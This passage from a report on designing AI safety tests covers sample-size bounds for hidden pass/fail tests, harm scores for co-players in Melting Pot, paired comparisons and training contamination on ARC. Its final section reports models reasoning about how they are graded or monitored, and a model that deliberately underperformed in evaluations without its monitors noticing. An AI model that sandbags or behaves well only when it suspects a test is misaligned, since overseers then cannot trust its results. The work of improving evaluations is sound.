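A safety test can give less feedback than a contest because it doesn't have to rank anyone. Suppose the testers answer only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier answer is "fail", so a fourth version is whatever the developer would submit after three failures, regardless of which scenarios the test contains. The developer could have planned the whole sequence of versions in advance, so the union bound for fixed entries applies.

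For a false pass, only errors in the model's favour matter. To keep the chance of overrating any of $k$ versions by more than $\varepsilon$ below 5%, the testers need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(20k)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent scenarios. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 600 for one version and 1,060 for ten. Ten attempts cost less than twice as much as one, even though the developer reuses the same hidden test. The guarantee disappears if the testers explain why a version failed, and it weakens if the developer keeps using the test after a pass.

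Developers can't easily fix a fault without a description of it, so organisers could provide full recordings of games from the practice scenarios while revealing only the verdict from the hidden ones. Contests that need a running ranking could use the Ladder or, with a suitable training score, Thresholdout. Organisers should limit separate scores for each game, because these let teams learn more from every submission.

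### Publishing the record

Organisers can publish the number of scored submissions and the gap between practice and final scores without writing new scenarios. Singh and colleagues go further and want every result to stay public, including those of private variants. Readers can use such a record to estimate the selection effect.

The gap is most useful when reported alongside the same gap for reference agents. The record should also include the exact version tested, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the Arena leaderboard was the same one the company offered to customers.

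Companies may object to revealing unreleased models, and they may be tempted to label some runs as debugging to keep them out of the count. Independent testers who run the models themselves could log every run and publish the number of runs without describing each version.

### Scores for harm to others

Even a test used honestly and only once would have rewarded the Melting Pot agents that exploited or killed their co-players, because the score did not measure what happened to those co-players. Organisers can measure the harm by comparing the background agents' rewards with the rewards they earn when reference agents replace the focal agents. If harm has a separate pass mark, developers cannot make up for it with high rewards for their own agents.

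The background agents' average score can stay the same even when one of them is harmed. If two background agents each earn 10 points with the reference agents, but one earns 18 and the other 2 with the tested agents, their average is 10 in both cases. Testers should therefore also look at the score of the worst-off background agent.

This requires a harder judgement about what counts as harm. Focal agents that refuse to feed free riders lower the free riders' rewards, but that may be what keeps the river clean. Someone has to decide before the test which losses are acceptable. Publishing another score would give developers another target to adjust to, so the hidden test should combine the two conditions in a single verdict.

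### How many scenarios a claim needs

The Melting Pot final provides a realistic budget example. Its 23 teams could nominate three entries each, or 69 in total. For all 69 scores to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, the simple bound requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(40\times69)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx1{,}585$$

independent scenarios, or about 1,600. The contest had 51. The table gives the requirement for other cases, always with entries fixed in advance and scores between 0 and 1:

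| Fixed entries | Error of 0.10 | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 | 2,952 |
| 69 | 397 | 1,585 | 6,339 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 8,478 |

Going from one entry to 69 roughly doubles the number of test scenarios needed, and halving the error quadruples it. Large test sets can be expensive. According to Reese and colleagues, training even the simpler TrojAI test models takes 5 to 10 hours each on a high-end graphics processor, so 1,600 of them would take 8,000 to 16,000 hours. Cooperation scenarios may need less computing, but someone has to design different co-players for them.

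The bound allows for the most variable scores possible. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 between scenarios, as the rough estimate for Melting Pot suggests, testers would need about 75 scenarios for one entry and 220 for 69 entries, using a normal approximation. They could use these smaller figures only if they had good evidence of how much scores vary, preferably from scenarios outside the test.

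Comparing two finalists can take fewer still. The testers run both in the same new scenarios and analyse the difference in each one, so any difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out. If both agents' scores have standard deviation $\tau$ and their correlation across scenarios is $r$, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2(1-r)\tau^2}{n}$$

The table uses $\tau=0.22$ and ignores episode noise:

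| Correlation between the finalists | Scenarios for a 95% margin of 0.05 | Scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 152 |
| 0 | 149 | 304 |
| −0.5 | 224 | 456 |

The scores of two versions of one agent may well have a correlation of 0.8. For an agent that cleans first and one that eats first, the correlation may be near zero or negative, and the saving from pairing disappears. The testers must also choose the finalists before they see any results from the new scenarios.

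A paired comparison shows which agent is better, but both may be unsafe. It is more useful for checking a new version against an older one with a good record in use. Even then, small losses can add up. If each of five successive versions is 0.05 worse than the one before and passes anyway, the fifth is 0.25 worse than the original. Testers can avoid this by comparing every version with the original.

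Averages are also a poor guide to rare, serious failures. A model that fails in a share $p$ of scenarios has at most an $e^{-pn}$ chance of passing $n$ independent scenarios without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 scenarios without a single failure. If the developer can try ten versions and is told only "pass" or "fail" for each, testers need about 530. If a model has no failures in 50 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

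### Distortions that no hidden test repairs

Keeping a test's scenarios secret protects them, but it can't fix a test that leaves out some kinds of co-player or uses a metric that rewards the wrong behaviour.

Hidden tasks can also be too similar to public ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened to the ARC puzzles. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They take this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data. They cannot say how much this training raised the scores or whether anyone intended it. A new hidden set in the same format would give the model the same advantage.

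A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and says this awareness limits what its alignment results show. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. An agent that cooperates only when it suspects a test could pass any number of new scenarios. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but they also need evidence from ordinary use. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools.
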